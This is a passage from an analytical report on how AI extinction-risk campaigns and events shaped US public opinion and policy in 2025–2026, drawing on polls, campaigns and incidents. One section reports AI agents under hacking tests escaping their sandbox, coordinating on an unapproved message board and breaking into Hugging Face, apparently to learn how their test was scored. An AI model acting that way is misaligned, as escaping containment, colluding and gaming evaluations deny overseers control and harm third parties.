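Some people who fear extinction, including Nate Soares, think this approach hides the real concern. The reader who questioned the reach of Hoes and Gilardi's study also argued that halting development would reduce many present harms, or at least give people time to deal with them. But the reader said that someone who thinks deepfakes are the real problem will look for a fix for deepfakes, perhaps using money and talent that could have gone to alignment, and then let development continue.

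Mowshowitz thinks the association made Republicans distrust the word "safety", which made it harder to get them to listen to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Concern about jobs could become partisan too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 50 percent of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32 percent of Republicans.

Trippenbach and colleagues only partly answer the charge of concealment. They want campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broad regulation, but they do not ask them to tell recruits about the larger danger. The Future of Life Institute was more open in April 2024, when one of its staff argued in *The Hill* that a convincing deepfake could set off a global catastrophe. ControlAI's proposal is harder to defend on this point. The reader suggested telling people that their concern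 matters and that a halt would help with it too, which is honest as long as it is true of that concern.

The other objection comes from people who worked on present harms first. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the 2023 letters angered many AI ethics researchers, partly because some signatories ran AI companies and could have slowed their own work. To these researchers, a safety group that takes up deepfakes or discrimination may seem to be using their cause, and the attention and funding that come with it, for a purpose they consider speculative.

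Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. The deepfake campaign partly supports this view, because women's groups and actors got lobbyists, legal analysis and publicity for something they already wanted. But ControlAI moved on after seven months, when the women in the fake images still had no law that held developers responsible.

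## What brought attention back in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Americans' fear of extinction from AI had recovered most of the way to its 2023 level. This was before MIRI's book and the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, and the polls show no clear effect from either. The subject returned to the front pages only in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked a company and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in alarm. These events probably caused most of the renewed attention, although advocates already had demands, draft laws and speakers ready.

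### Polls that repeated a question

In YouGov polls, Americans grew more concerned during 2025 and early 2026 that AI would end the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from its low of 36 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June (YouGov, 2025). It reached 45 percent in a survey of 1,099 people between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026), close to the 46 percent of April 2023. The total rise of 9 points exceeds the margin of error on the difference, about 5.5 points.

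The share of people who wanted "much more" regulation also rose, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 48 percent in spring 2026, which is higher than it was before the decline.

The recovery was uneven across political groups, however. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by about September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

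The Existential Risk Observatory surveys about 300 people at a time and, without mentioning AI, asks them to name possible causes of extinction. In April 2024, 15 percent named AI, compared with 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The rise from 15 to 24 percent is larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. Otto put little weight on the 24 percent alone but considered the upward trend robust. He still thought a majority was unlikely to back regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

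### Polls with other wording

Several pollsters wrote their own questions about extinction. YouGov ran a survey for Yahoo News on 23–27 October 2025, according to Android Central. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Politico poll from 13–15 September 2026, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

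| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

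These numbers come from differently worded questions, so they don't form a single trend. Fear almost certainly did not halve by June 2026 and then more than double by September. It is much easier to agree that something "could" threaten survival than that it is likely to cause extinction. Of the 63 percent in Politico's poll, 26 points came from people who saw only a moderate risk.

Some answers also seem inconsistent. In the Yahoo survey, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24 percent must have thought both were likely.

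### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The proposed prohibition had no time limit, unlike the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter, but it did not cover existing products or most AI research.

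More than 800 people had signed by the launch. They included Hinton, as well as Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had both signed the 2023 letter. People from well outside the field also signed, including Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Unlike that statement, which required nothing of them, the new one called on them to give up what some of them said they were building.

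The statement was easy to sign because it was short, but it did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how a regulator would recognize a system on its way to superintelligence. A company could support the prohibition and keep training larger models on the grounds that none of them was superintelligent yet. MIRI tried to address this problem in its draft treaty by limiting chips.

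The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a poll of 2,000 American adults with the statement. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. Half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that makes the question easier to agree with. People who knew more about AI were more likely to see its risks as a good reason not to develop it, so ignorance does not explain the opposition. The institute conducted the poll before it released the statement, so the results cannot show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

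### Campaigns and events on one timeline

| Period | Campaigns | Events | Poll readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a strong model | YouGov: 37% concerned about extinction |
| April–June 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which AI kills humanity | | YouGov: 43% |
| August–December 2025 | MIRI's book; the superintelligence statement | News coverage of Adam Raine's suicide | Observatory: 24% name AI |
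| January–March 2026 | The joint march in London | Layoffs and disputes over data centers | YouGov: 45% (to 2 April) |
| April–June 2026 | | Anthropic restricts Mythos; the US government has two models withdrawn | *The Argument*: 6% call AI a top-two issue |
| July–August 2026 | StopAI's Wynd Kaufmyn goes to jail | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| September 2026 | | A researcher's resignation from Anthropic; AI company heads support a slower pace | Quinnipiac: 73% concerned about survival |

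A campaign that comes just before a rise may not have caused it. Testing this fairly means considering what else was happening and what the poll would probably have shown without the campaign.

### The rise by June 2025

MIRI's book came out three months after YouGov's June poll and the superintelligence statement four months after, so neither could have caused the rise to 43 percent. *AI 2027* is a better candidate, since it was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and was widely read among people who follow AI.

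*AI 2027* seems to have had little effect on concern about extinction, which rose by 6 points between March and June, about as much as concerns unrelated to the scenario. The share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. The shares who were very concerned about people depending too much on technology, losing their creativity and spending less time face to face each rose by 5 points too. The comparison is rough because the extinction figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned.

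Layoffs do not explain the rise either. In June 2025, 35 percent of workers worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI, the same share as in March 2024. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen to 31 percent, from 48 percent in August 2024.

Americans had become more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March and 47 percent in June. YouGov (2025) found 45 percent that August, and the figure was 46 percent the following spring, so nearly all of the change happened in the first half of 2025. Its cause is unclear. Growing familiarity with AI probably isn't enough to explain it, since people who used AI at least weekly were much more positive about it than everyone else. Politics may have played a part, because AI companies grew closer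 to the Trump administration in the first half of 2025, and liberals' fear of extinction has grown since 2023 while conservatives' has not.

### The book and the statement

YouGov's figure was 45 percent in spring 2026. It should have stayed near 43 percent if the book and the statement had no effect. Allowing for sampling error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 7, so a modest effect is possible, but there is no sign of one.

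The Observatory's figures don't show whether the campaigns caused the increase, though at first the figures look more favorable to them. The share it reported rose by 3 points in the year to April 2024. At that pace, it would have reached about 20 percent by December 2025 without any new campaign. It reached 24 percent, but the 4-point difference is within the margin of error for a single survey of that size. The later jump to 34 percent is too large for the old trend to explain, but there are too few readings to tell which of the year's campaigns or events was responsible.

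Everyday worries about AI grew over roughly the same period. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. Layoffs and data centers made people angrier about AI and gave the press reasons to cover it critically, but YouGov's extinction figure barely changed as these disputes spread.

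### Mythos alarmed officials more than the public

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organizations so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers got similar tools. YouGov finished its spring poll on 2 April, so the news can have had little or no effect on the 45 percent figure.

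Later polls suggest public concern about AI changed little. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, after Mythos and after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent a year earlier, and the sample was large enough to detect a big shift.

AI was also still a low priority for voters. In the poll for *The Argument*, which ended on 3 June, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and named AI a top issue. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI. Based on these rounded figures, roughly one in fourteen of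 those who expected extinction named AI a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of those who did not expect it.

In a discussion of the poll, Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this. Jain compared it to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it.

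### From the Hugging Face break-in to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

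The break-in was the kind of loss of control that advocates had predicted for years, yet a month later most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of it. The consultancy had expected talk of jobs and children to make warnings of catastrophe believable, but had not foreseen that people would also need a real incident. Once participants heard about the break-in, they began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* unprompted.

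In September 2026, AI company insiders drew attention back to AI safety. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes a weekend of worried blog posts from OpenAI. On Monday, 7 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and had once worked at MIRI, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

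A similar post by a departing OpenAI researcher in May 2024 had drawn about one twenty-sixth as many views as Coxon's, so the circumstances probably mattered more than the message. The break-in was one of those circumstances. Josh of Arc (2026) points out another in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*: news of a mathematical breakthrough spread within hours of Coxon's post. An unreleased OpenAI model had coordinated 10,000 agents for 88 hours and solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. People were hearing that AI was dangerous just as they saw new evidence of how capable it was, and no poll can separate the two effects.

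Some commentators thought the coverage had gone much too far. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, noted that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and argued that the panic distracted from regulators who no longer functioned. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but the ten days of debate "absurd and irresponsible". On the American left, Cooper (2026), in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, dismissed the warnings in *The American Prospect*, while Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Cooper's request for evidence is reasonable for forecasts of extinction, but by then there was plenty of evidence that developers could lose control of their agents.

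SmarterArticles concluded that the September warnings raised belief in the danger but that "nothing happened" as a result. Neither claim is well supported. Politico's 63 percent figure cannot show a rise because no earlier poll used the same question. The blog's main evidence for public inaction is the size of PauseAI's London march in February, about six months before the warnings. The public response was small for a threat of extinction, but PauseAI's recruitment surged after the warnings, and its November march was more than three times as large as the February one.

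It is also unclear how many people changed their minds. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. Republicans may have been hard to reach because Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-September 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The Hugging Face story had been effective with conservatives in the focus groups, but those were held in August, before Trump's comment.

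Most people wanted milder measures than MIRI or PauseAI did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. More people feared what humans would do with AI (52 percent) than what AI agents would do on their own (33 percent), even after a summer of news about rogue agents.

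### Had advocates prepared the officials?

The usual explanation for the Trump administration's change of course in spring 2026 is that officials saw what Mythos could do. The timing fits, since advocates' briefings and reports had not led Trump to replace the AI order he revoked, but a new one followed within two months of Mythos.

The order's content fits even better with the view that Mythos, rather than advocates' briefings, persuaded the administration. The order deals with hacking, which Mythos was good at, and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which advocates had spent years explaining to officials. If the briefings had been persuasive, the order would probably have included something about those subjects.

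The event probably gave alarmed officials the motive to act, but they also needed a way to respond, and advocates had helped more with that. The government already had an institute that tested frontier models, thanks partly to the groups that had worked on Biden's order. Without it, officials would have had to find the staff and design the tests in the middle of a crisis.

Better evidence could settle how much the preparation mattered:

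- Drafts and memos from before April 2026 would show whether officials already had a plan waiting.
- If the Center for AI Policy's advice mattered, the congressional offices it visited should have acted sooner in 2026 than similar offices it never reached.
- Officials could explain where their ideas came from, although they have reasons to credit their own judgment.

The best way to study changes in public opinion is to survey the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July, so it can see which of them changed their minds. Another round that asked whether they had heard of the break-in, the book or the superintelligence statement could show which of these came before a change of mind.

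Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, so his resignation did not prompt the bill. They formally presented it on 23 September, two weeks after his post. Its central demand closely resembles one that the Future of Life Institute had made eleven months earlier and that MIRI had been making since 2024. This doesn't prove that either group supplied the idea, but the demand was public before the news made it timely.

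### What the 2024 strategies had ready

| Strategy in 2024 | Press coverage at the time | Effect on public awareness | Ready when attention returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's call for a halt | Little | None visible | A bestselling book, a draft treaty and two practiced speakers |
| PauseAI's protests | High for their size | None visible | Trained volunteers and a way to sign up |
| Quiet policy work | Very little | None intended | Government testers and placed staff; a model bill whose sponsor had closed |
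| SB 1047 | The most of any campaign | Concern about extinction did not rise | Two weaker state laws already passed |
| StopAI's blockades | Mostly local | None visible | A jailed protester whom journalists wanted to interview |
| National security | Some, mainly for the Gladstone report | None visible | Officials who already knew the argument |
| Deepfakes and other familiar harms | Some | Not measured for extinction | Unions and women's groups with experience of AI bills |

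None of the campaigns visibly raised public concern in 2024, but the polls were too small to detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

The campaigns differed much more in their lasting results, which press coverage did not reliably reflect. MIRI was nearly silent in 2024 and spent the time on material that journalists and politicians could use later. The Center for AI Policy also had a detailed text, but the center had closed long before Congress took an interest. Money explains much of this difference, since MIRI had large reserves and the center did not.

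People also did not necessarily use what the organizations had prepared. PauseAI's sign-up page clearly drew users in September, and Kaufmyn's jailing led to a long interview with ControlAI's Connor Leahy on national television. The state laws were binding regardless of public attention. It is much harder to show that a legislator opened MIRI's draft treaty because of the break-in, or that an official who acted on Mythos remembered a briefing from 2024.
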